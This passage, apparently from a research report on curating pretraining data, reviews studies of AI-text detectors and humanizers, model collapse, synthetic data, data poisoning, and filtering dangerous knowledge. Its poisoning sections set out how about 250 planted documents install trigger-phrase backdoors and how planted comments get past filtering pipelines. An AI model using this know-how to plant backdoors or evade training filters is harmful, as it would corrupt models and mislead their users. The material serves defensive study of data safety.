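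Checking each attempt against a detector is cheap. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024) lists a GPTZero subscription at $12.99 for 300,000 words, or about 2 cents for a 500-word page. Some companies on its list, including ZeroGPT and Phrasly, offer both a detector and a humanizer. But the cost adds up for a mass publisher. The 18 linked sites that He and Govindan found had more than 290,000 posts, and checking ten versions of each at GPTZero's price would cost about $63,000. Running Binoculars on a rented GPU would cost about $600, although a page that passes Binoculars may well fail a better detector.

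Rewriting also tends to make the text worse. Masrour and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the more fluent of two passages, the original and a humanized version. It chose the humanized version 26% of the time for the best tools and less than 3% for the worst.

The curator has to score the whole crawl, including pages that nobody tried to disguise. The Decoder reports that Pangram 4's API costs 5 cents per 100 words. At 300 words a page, scoring the 1.59 billion readable pages in an average crawl would cost about $240 million.

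Wrongful removals are harder to avoid than computing costs. A curator who flags more text to catch an evader also loses human-written pages across the web, while a failed attempt loses the evader only one draft. At the error rates measured on student essays, switching to Pangram's retrained classifier would wrongly remove about 38 million more pages from an average crawl. Error rates on real pages could be higher, as Visokay and colleagues found with the open Pangram model.

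Curators have two advantages over evaders. Evaders usually can't see which pages a developer's private filter removed, so they have to practice on public detectors and hope the results carry over. Curators can also rescore old crawls with a newer detector, so a page that passes today may fail later.

### Who on the web has a reason to evade?

Most of the demand for humanizers seems to have little to do with training data. Masrour and colleagues write that the tools are sold mainly to students, with others aimed at search marketers, who may generate hundreds of blog posts and don't want search engines to recognize them as AI-written. Sellers also want web publishers as customers. *Is Pangram AI Detector Accurate?* (Gherman, 2026), a page on the website of the humanizer StealthGPT, carries a banner for a plugin for WordPress, the website software. The plugin rewrites text and places it in a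 draft post, ready to publish. The test texts in the public leaderboard that Wang and colleagues used also include blog posts, marketing copy and news articles.

This is evidence that humanizers are available, but there seems to be no published estimate of how many web pages have been through one. The benefit to publishers may be small. Most of the generated sites that He and Govindan found were run for money, so their owners would care about search traffic, but these sites already ranked almost as high on Bing as other sites. If that is typical, a publisher gains little by hiding AI authorship from a search engine, although many may pay for a humanizer anyway because they fear a penalty. Detectors flag a large share of the recent web, so many generated pages are clearly undisguised.

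Most evasion of training filters is therefore probably unintentional. A marketer who rewrites a post to protect its search ranking also makes it harder for a curator to remove. A company that gives a model five old blog posts and asks for another in the same voice is doing roughly what Epoch AI tested, without thinking about detectors. Planted text is the exception, since its author has a much stronger reason to get past training filters.

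### What survives the filter

Even if few pages use these methods, they make up a larger share of the generated text that remains after filtering. Let *a* be the share of generated pages in a style the detector handles badly, *m*ₕ its miss rate on that style and *m*ₑ its miss rate on the rest. The hard style's share of the missed pages is

a·mₕ / [a·mₕ + (1 − a)·mₑ]

Suppose a tenth of generated pages imitate a particular writer and GPTZero performs as it did in Epoch AI's test. It would miss 10.8% of the imitations and 0.7% of the other generated pages, or 1.7% of all generated pages. Imitations would then make up 64% of the generated pages that pass the filter, up from 10% before filtering.

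A detector's accuracy on an ordinary sample therefore overstates how well it would do on the pages that remain after filtering. Running the same detector again at the same threshold would find nothing, because every remaining page has already passed. If the curator added a second detector with the same two miss rates, and its errors were independent of the first one's within each style, it would miss about 7% of the remaining generated pages, four times its rate on the original mix. Pangram 4 showed the same effect when it did much worse than usual on the benchmark texts that the open Pangram model had missed.

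The surviving text may also be less reliable. Wang and colleagues compared numbers, names and quoted phrases before and after humanizing. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wording, but the range was still 11% to 58% for numbers and names alone. The tool that best evaded the detectors had the highest rate, but the relationship between evasion and these changes across all 11 tools was too weak to be reliable. The comparison covers only 20 documents per tool, and the automatic checker sometimes counted a harmless change as an error.

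*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) trained a small model against a detector and found that the model evaded it mainly by simplifying its language, which did not become richer or more human-like. A quality classifier might remove some of this text, but changed numbers in otherwise fluent prose would be much harder to detect.

A curator can assess a detector more realistically by testing it on humanized text, imitations and base-model output separately from plainly prompted text. The curator can also run a different kind of detector on a sample of the pages that the filter kept. If the second detector flags more of them than its false-positive rate would explain, the first one is missing generated text. If it doesn't, the filtered corpus may be clean, or both detectors may be missing the same kinds of generated text.

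## What generated text does to a model trained on it

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of recent pages are generated, so even a good filter leaves many millions of generated pages in a corpus. It is hard to say how much harm these pages do. The best-known warning comes from experiments in which models learn repeatedly from their own output, which is not quite what happens on the web.

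### How repeated copying loses information

Suppose a researcher measures the average sentence length in each of 100 human-written texts and fits a bell curve to the results. The researcher then draws 100 new values from the curve, discards the originals, fits a second curve to the new values, and keeps repeating the process.

Each estimate of the variance is correct on average, but the errors multiply from round to round. An estimate that is 10% too high followed by one that is 10% too low leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original variance. With *n* values per round, the typical variance after *g* rounds is roughly e^(−g/(n−1)) times the original.

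Rare kinds of text disappear much sooner. If 1% of texts are of some unusual kind, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none of them. The next model then can't learn to produce such texts, so they can't come back.

| Rounds | Typical variance, compared with the original | Chance that the unusual kind has vanished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.36 | 98% |
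| 500 | 0.006 | 99% |

In the remaining 1% of cases after 500 rounds, the unusual kind has almost always displaced everything else. Larger samples greatly slow the narrowing. With a million values per round, the variance would take about 700,000 rounds to halve. But a fact that appears once in a million texts still has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round.

The idea that training on generated text would degrade language models comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses the rare parts of the original distribution, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original. It also proves that if a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to samples from the previous fit, with a fixed sample size and no original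 data kept, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. Besides this sampling error, real models can err because the network cannot represent the true distribution or because training does not find the best fit.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. For every block of 64 tokens, the model wrote the next 64, and this output became the training data for the next round. When later rounds used only generated text, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. When each round included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. The second version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

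The method for choosing the model's words also matters. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards variety by design. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, compared it with methods that choose words partly at random. Pure sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged, a temperature of 0.9 shifts them toward more likely words, and top-k sampling draws from only the 50 most likely tokens. The table shows perplexity on real Wikipedia text after nine rounds in which each model was trained only on the previous model's output.

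| Method | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human text only | 29.3 | 13.4 |
| Beam search | 78.1 | 88.9 |
| Pure sampling | 58.6 | 14.8 |
| Top-k sampling | 48.4 | 19.0 |
| Temperature of 0.9 | 44.6 | 23.7 |

Beam search was far worse than any of the random methods, and people rarely use it for open-ended writing. SmolLM2, the newer of the two models, lost only about 10% with pure sampling. So the most dramatic examples of collapse are probably due largely to beam search.

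### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

A larger problem is that these experiments throw away most or all of the human text. Developers don't do this, and old crawls remain available. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) repeated the process in two ways, with each model's output either replacing the previous training data or being added to it. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Loss on held-out stories rose from round to round when new text replaced old, but stayed the same or fell when the text accumulated.

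The accumulated datasets were also larger, which could have explained the result. A further experiment tested this with a fully generated dataset that grew at the same rate. Performance still got worse, although more slowly, so keeping the original text matters.

They explain the difference with linear regression, where the error has an exact formula. Let E₁ be the error of the first model, which learns from real data only. If every round replaces the data, the error after *n* rounds is

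E₁ × n

If the data accumulates, it is

E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E₁. The reason is that round *i* supplies only a fraction 1/*i* of the data, so its noise shifts the model by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. After ten rounds the error is 10 times E₁ with replacement and 1.55 times E₁ with accumulation.

An error that stays below a limit can still be much larger than it would have been with human data. Ten rounds of fresh human data would have cut the error to about a tenth of E₁, whereas in this formula generated data never brings it below E₁. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites 2024 work by Kazdan and colleagues for a similar finding, that a model trained on accumulated real and generated data ends up worse than one trained purely on real data.

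### Can a small share cancel the gains from more data?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, looked at a single round of training and asked what happens as the corpus grows while the generated share stays fixed. In their simplest case, also a linear regression, generated examples follow a slightly different rule from real ones. For large datasets, the error on real data is approximately

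σ²d/n + p²c²

where σ² is the noise in the data, *d* the number of input features, *n* the number of training examples, *p* the generated share and c² the size of the mismatch between the two rules. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The table sets σ² and c² to 1.

| Examples per feature | Error with no generated data | With 1% generated | With 25% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.064 |
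| 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00020 | 0.063 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.063 |

A 1% share barely changes the error in the first row but makes it about 100 times as large in the last. A mismatch of 1 is severe, and a smaller c² would delay the effect in proportion.

If the formula held for language models, the harm from each additional generated page would be proportional to the share of generated text already in the corpus, because the second term depends on the square of that share. A page missed when 25% of the corpus is generated would do nearly eight times as much damage as one missed at 3.3%. The detector in the earlier example, which cuts the share from 25% to 3.3%, would lower the floor on the error by a factor of about 59. The open Pangram model, which leaves 8.9%, would lower it by a factor of about 8. These figures assume that the text a detector misses has the same mismatch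 as the text it catches, but missed text may be closer to human writing, or it may contain more errors.

The researchers also trained language models on a mix of BabiStories, a collection of stories, and stories generated by a small GPT-2 model trained on that collection. Even moderate amounts of generated stories slowed the improvement from more training data. The predicted plateau did not appear within the experiment, though the researchers expect that it would eventually. They did observe a plateau in small networks that classify handwritten digits.

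Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers comes from their different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model has collapsed if its error keeps growing over the rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues say it has collapsed if its error stops falling as the data grows. Both can be right, because the accumulation formula gives an error that stays bounded but never drops below E₁.

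The accumulation model and *Strong Model Collapse* make different assumptions about the mismatch between generated and real data. In the accumulation model, the generator is fitted to real data, so its errors shrink as the initial real dataset grows. *Strong Model Collapse* holds the mismatch, c², fixed regardless of the amount of data. Which assumption suits the web depends on whether language models keep getting closer to human writing, and chat training may stop them from doing so.

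The two setups also treat new human writing differently. The accumulation experiments add only generated text after the first round, which the researchers describe as close to a worst case. In *Strong Model Collapse*, real data grows along with generated data, but the floor remains because the generated share stays the same. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), which uses another simple statistical model, finds that collapse always occurs when training on generated data alone, but that when real data is included, whether it occurs depends on the amount of generated data.

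The "real" text in the experiments on both sides was also generated, because language models wrote TinyStories and BabiStories. The experiments can therefore show what happens when a small model's output is mixed with a larger model's, but not what is lost when either replaces human writing.

### Removing generated text before training

According to *Strong Model Collapse*, a developer who could tell human-written text from generated text should give the generated text a weight that falls toward zero as the corpus grows. A fixed weight doesn't remove the floor on the model's error. In practice the developer has to rely on a detector, and Drayson and colleagues tested whether an imperfect one is good enough.

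Their detector had an AUROC of 0.986 on text like its training data and 0.943 on new subjects and a new model. Instead of deleting everything above a threshold, they drew training texts at random with weights based on the detector's estimate *q* that a text was generated:

weight ∝ (1 − q)^b

They set *b* at about 7.5 because the detector tended to overestimate *q*. At that setting, a text with a *q* of 10% was more than 80 times as likely to be drawn as one with a *q* of 50%. In the version shown in the table, the pool was one-third human text, one-third text from the latest model and one-third text from earlier models.

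| Model and method of generation | Perplexity at the start | After nine rounds, all text | After nine rounds, weighted by detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, top-k sampling | 29.2 | 31.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-2, pure sampling | 29.3 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
| SmolLM2, top-k sampling | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| SmolLM2, temperature of 0.9 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.6 |

With a third of the text still human, nine rounds of unfiltered training raised perplexity by only 4% to 9%. The detector prevented most of this deterioration.

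When human and generated text were equally common, the weighted method beat a perfect detector that removed every generated text. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen generated text is useful. But the method also drew 1.5 times as many texts as the pool contained, repeating some of them, so the models may have had more training. That could explain this result and some of the improvement in the table.

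The experiment fine-tuned models of 117 million and 360 million parameters that were already pretrained on English, and the detector only had to recognize text from those two small models. A detector of this kind could miss nearly all pages generated by this year's models.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores blocks of documents for narrow vocabulary, missing rare phrases and unusually close agreement among three small language models about how predictable the text is, then removes the most suspicious blocks. In a small fine-tuning test, generated text had not reduced accuracy, so removing it could not show a benefit. Pruning became risky once it removed more text than the generated portion, a mistake a curator could easily make by overestimating the size of that portion.

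### Generated text that developers want

Some developers try to remove generated pages, but many also make synthetic training data on purpose. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated more than a trillion tokens to find out which methods work. They started with FineWeb pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had scored 4 or 5, and used Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to rewrite them with different prompts. For each prompt, they then trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

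| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Half rewritten as math problems with solutions | 15.31 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half rewritten as FAQs | 14.45 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half rewritten as textbook-like passages of facts | 11.81 |
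| DCLM, no rewriting | 13.77 |
| The high-scoring FineWeb pages, no rewriting | 11.82 |

Generated text in all four new formats (math problems, tables, FAQs and tutorials) beat DCLM, the best of the ordinary web corpora. Only one of the eight older prompts the researchers tried, the one for varied questions and answers, also beat DCLM. Even the Wikipedia-style version, however, improved on the source pages. A larger generator didn't help; the 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored 14.76 on the math prompt. The researchers used these findings to build FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens.

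Some of the gain may come from format. The benchmarks include reading comprehension, school math problems and questions about tables, so a corpus full of worked problems and question-answer pairs gives a model practice at similar tasks. Still, these results give little support to the claim that generated text is harmful in itself.

These developers know much more about their data than a curator knows about a stray page. They chose the generator and can replace it. Each rewritten document is based on a source that passed a quality filter, which limits how much the model needs to make up. They can train a small model on the output of each prompt, drop the prompts that do badly, and decide how much of the corpus will be rewritten text. A stray page could come from any model, with or without a reliable source, and may have been published without anyone reading it, and the curator doesn't know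 how many such pages there are.

The effect of generated text seems to depend particularly on whether it rephrases an existing document. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no sign of deterioration after one round of training on a mixture of natural and rephrased text. Textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch led to notably higher loss on other kinds of text, especially when the training budget was small. In terms of the earlier formula, rephrasing probably keeps c² low. The web contains both kinds of generated text, such as a company's press release polished by a model and an article generated from a one-line prompt, and no study seems to have measured how common each is.

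### Do newer crawls produce worse models?

If stray generated text were very harmful, models trained on recent crawls should do worse than models trained on old ones. Hugging Face made the first large comparison in 2024, while building FineWeb. It trained 192 models of 1.8 billion parameters, two for each crawl, on 27 billion tokens each. Models trained on some crawls did far better than models trained on others. The team checked for changes in the most common sites and for leaked benchmark questions, but could not explain the difference.

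The last few crawls were among the good ones. The team also counted phrases that ChatGPT favors, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency was roughly constant until spring 2023, then rose steeply. So the growth in generated text had at least not done drastic damage. The team warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs. Generated text was also much less common then than it is now.

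Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, extended the comparison to 2025. They trained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year of FineWeb-Edu, and did the same for DCLM up to 2022 and for Nemotron-CC, an Nvidia corpus, up to 2024. They then tested every model on every year in its corpus. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year *t* of a model trained on year *s*, the cost of training on the wrong year is

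ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

This drop in performance grew steadily with the gap between the years, and it was larger when an older model predicted newer text than the other way around. In another experiment, models trained on only the last five years of FineWeb usually predicted the following year's web pages and biomedical abstracts better than models trained on all earlier years. They had no clear advantage on scientific preprints.

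These results favor recent data, but they don't show that its generated text is harmless. The test pages for 2024 and 2025 also contain generated text, so a model scores better on them if it has learned to predict chatbot prose. Recent biomedical abstracts may have the same problem. An equal loss on human writing from every year would be more informative, but L(t, t) is measured on a different set of pages for each year.

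Web text also changes from year to year for reasons unrelated to language models. Pages have become longer, and the mix of subjects was shifting long before 2022. In 2017 Common Crawl widened its coverage, and the number of hosts in FineWeb-Edu doubled. Recent crawls also include many pages that people wrote years earlier, which may partly explain why newer models perform better on old text than older models do on new text.

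No large published test isolates the effect of stray generated text. Mohri and colleagues found that large models tolerate junk, but their pool ends before 2023, so their finding doesn't answer the question. They say that false content that looks just like good text could be harmful, though they did not find much of it in that pool. Generated pages are an obvious way for such content to become more common.

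A fairer test would use two corpora made from the same recent crawl. One would leave out the pages that a good detector flags, and the other would leave out the same number of unflagged pages, matched for subject, length and type of site. The researchers would train a model on each and compare the two on recent text that people are known to have written. They should also test the models on obscure facts, because early collapse affects rare information first, and that loss could easily go unnoticed in an average score.

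A small version would cost only about $25,000, assuming 20 models, $4 per GPU-hour, and the little over 300 GPU-hours that Hugging Face used per model. That would be enough to detect a large effect at 1.8 billion parameters. It would not settle whether a small share of generated text limits much larger models trained on trillions of tokens, where *Strong Model Collapse* predicts the greatest harm.

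## Harmful and planted documents that get past the filter

The harm from generated text probably depends mostly on its share of the corpus, and the same seems to be true of text that is simply corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on clean text with matching models for which they had corrupted a share ε of the training tokens. Perplexity on clean text rose by a proportion of roughly

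Δ ≈ Cε^a

where *C* and *a* vary with the model's size and the length of training. Standard smooth models of learning predict that *a* is 2, as in the p²c² term of the earlier formula, but the measured exponent was not a whole number. With any positive exponent, halving the share reduces the damage, so a filter that catches most of this text is worth having.

That reasoning can fail for planted documents, and perhaps for dangerous knowledge, where a few misses may be enough to matter.

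### How many planted documents does it take?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each training set. The documents taught the model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the phrase.

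Planting 250 documents worked at every model size, while planting 100 failed at every size. After the trigger phrase, the perplexity of the output rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. Bigger models normally train on more text, and the largest ones here trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they were not much harder to affect. This suggests that the planted share of the training data was not what mattered. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

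The researchers got a similar result with a backdoor that made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. In the fine-tuning, the number of planted examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

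For a filter, the consequence is simple. If people plant *N* documents and the filter has sensitivity *s*, about N(1 − s) of them get through. For 250 to get through,

N = 250 / (1 − s)

| Sensitivity to planted documents | Number planted for 250 to get through |
|---|---|
| 50% | 500 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

A filter with 99% sensitivity would therefore fail against 25,000 planted documents. It would need 99.6% sensitivity to reduce them to 100, the number that had no effect in the experiments.

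Raising sensitivity that far would mean wrongly removing many pages for each planted document caught, because planted documents are so rare. Suppose the 25,000 documents are in an average crawl with 1.59 billion readable pages, and the filter has a false-positive rate of only 0.1%. It would catch 24,750 planted documents and wrongly remove about 1.6 million other pages, or about 64 for each planted document caught.

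The table also assumes that each document has an independent chance of getting through. But planted documents with the same purpose are likely to resemble one another, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or almost none. A sensitivity of 99% across many kinds of planted text could mean that the filter misses every document of one kind in a hundred, and an attacker who can test documents against public filters will look for that kind.

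The 250 figure may not be universal. Anthropic's summary of the study says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviors, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work found harder to plant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The study also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since found that planted behavior can survive this training and gets stronger as models get larger.

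### Getting planted text into a corpus

According to Anthropic, an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data at all. Most crawled pages never reach the final corpus, and the attacker doesn't control which ones do.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds that text posted as public comments would get past filtering. They replaced existing comments with planted ones in pages from a Common Crawl release, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the pages through the same kind of pipeline that produced Olmo 3.

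| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rules, language filter and quality classifier | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, someone would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which have no comment section, to get 250 planted comments into the corpus. The paper describes this as feasible with automated posting. The filters rejected pages with planted comments only slightly more often than pages with their original comments, with 5.5% and 7.2% respectively passing the last step. These filters accept or reject each document as a whole, so a short comment gets the same result as the article above it.

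But the figure of 250 documents in this calculation comes from Souly and colleagues, whose planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain only about 3% as much text, and nobody has shown that this is enough.

Graf and colleagues did test how such text affects models, but with larger amounts. They trained models to favor one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their smallest test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, planted text was 0.001% of the training tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At the 0.13% rate, planting that many would take about 8 million pages. The model preferred the favored company in 63.7% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without planted text. After ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 53.6% with planted text and 51.3% without, but the test had few questions, so this difference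 could be noise.

In this experiment, fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for a backdoor. A mild preference that affects every answer may be easier to train away than a behavior that clean training never triggers.

People are already publishing text intended for models, as with Nepenthes and Poison Fountain, described earlier. The best-known suspected case of propaganda aimed at models is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in many languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect that their operators are writing for language models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. A study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* later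 that year found a rate of only about 5%, and suggested that chatbots used these sites mainly when better sources were scarce. Many chatbots search the web as they answer, so neither result shows that the claims entered through pretraining.

Curators have some defenses besides a better classifier. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction or filtering them separately from the article. A curator could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added user text with more suspicion. Rewriting pages with a language model, as some developers do to make synthetic data, removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. A quality classifier is also unlikely to filter out a planted claim written in clear prose, because it scores pages more on style than on accuracy.

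Anthropic argues that timing somewhat favors the defender. An attacker has to publish the planted documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This helps only if the developer knows roughly what to look for, since a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Some biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it could help both a vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a weapon. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous questions. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can reverse that training, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the model from learning the material.

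A language model compiled the keyword list for the two-step filter described earlier from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Only documents containing at least two of the keywords went on to the classifier. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same 550-billion-token corpus. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model scored each answer separately,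 without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no clear loss in unrelated subjects.

To see whether the knowledge would come back easily, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, while safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content. It quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models.

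In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much of an obstacle, since each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. Good data may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably require scarcer expertise.

The filter must have missed some relevant documents, yet the models still scored near chance on the harder version of the test. A few missed documents are therefore not always enough to teach a model a subject, at least for models of this size. This result is more encouraging than the backdoor results, but larger models can learn more from each example.

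Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's own experiments. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter eliminated about a third of the model's advantage over chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

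Scores on tests of general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. Two-thirds of the advantage remained, although some of it may have come from test-taking shortcuts rather than dangerous knowledge. The two studies used different models, filters and versions of the test, so the size of the gap between their results is hard to interpret.

A classifier's test score isn't enough to show how well it will filter real web pages, so curators also need to train a model on the filtered text and test its knowledge. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on documents that a language model had generated, using the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. A large model given written instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers tried it as a second check on documents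 the small one flagged. The language model trained on the resulting data showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differed too much from the generated test documents.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Dangerous knowledge can appear in a few sentences of an otherwise harmless page, but a document filter must remove the whole page or keep all of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing only the relevant tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology and everything else.

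Researchers trained a classifier to label each token as medical or not, using the text before and after it, because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or computer security. They then either replaced medical tokens with a placeholder or left them visible but prevented the language model from learning to predict them. The second approach keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from the medical tokens it sees.

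Rathi and Radford measured the effect by calculating how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the factor was more than 7,000 when they replaced tokens and about 30 when they filtered documents. Both factors grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in more distant subjects.

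Labeling errors make filtering much less effective. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels, which were also imperfect, on about 11% of tokens. To simulate a worse classifier, the researchers flipped some of its labels at random. Flipping one in ten would raise the error rate to about 19%. The first few added errors did the most damage, and further errors did less once the classifier was already poor. As with planted text, a small amount of leaked material can undo much of the filter's effect.

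One remedy is to lower the threshold so that the filter catches almost all the hazardous text, even though most of what it removes is harmless. Suppose 20 billion tokens in a trillion-token corpus are hazardous, and a filter removes 200 billion tokens, including 99% of the hazardous ones. Its precision is only about 10%, but the corpus loses just 18% of its harmless text. A large enough model can learn ordinary subjects from what is left.

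Rathi and Radford tested this with models of up to 521 million parameters, using filters that removed as much as half the tokens. With more training computation, the aggressive filters came closer to the ideal of poor medical performance and good performance elsewhere. They also made the models worse at everything for a given amount of computation, so a developer who wants the extra safety has to use a larger training run or accept a weaker model. The researchers measured performance mainly by how well the models predicted text. The effect on a rare skill whose few good sources all resemble the hazardous ones is less clear.

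The trend may not continue either. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective again if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. Medicine is also a large, well-labeled subject, whereas the most dangerous topics are narrow and have few examples for training a classifier.

### Can removing bad text backfire?

Toxic text is usually removed because models imitate their training data, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that some exposure to it can make a model easier to correct later. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25%.

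They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Steering shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while the model writes. Preference training teaches the model to favor better answers over worse ones. The table shows average toxicity scores, where lower is better, for responses to prompts about minorities and other groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
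|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model at first but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering damaged its general language ability more than the clean model's. But even weak steering made it less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, with much less damage to language ability. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data, and it rose with larger shares.

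Li and colleagues think the added 4chan text gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made it possible to suppress toxicity without changing much else. Simple classifiers applied to the model's activations did recognize toxic text somewhat more accurately when the model had been trained with 4chan data.

This is decent evidence against removing every toxic page, particularly since toxicity filters also remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men. But it doesn't show that curators should aim for 10%, because the models were small, 4chan is an extreme source, and the benefit depended heavily on the treatment. Fine-tuning on good answers, for example, improved the score by less than two points. The models with 4chan data also trained on more text in total.

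The result doesn't transfer easily to dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a distinction between propensities, such as being abusive or trying to comply with a harmful request, and precise facts. A model can be abusive without having read any particular document, because it can combine ordinary words in an abusive way, but it is much less likely to know a specific laboratory technique it has never read about. This hypothesis fits the results for both propensities and facts. When the same researchers tested models that other developers had trained on text filtered for general harmfulness, those models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones.

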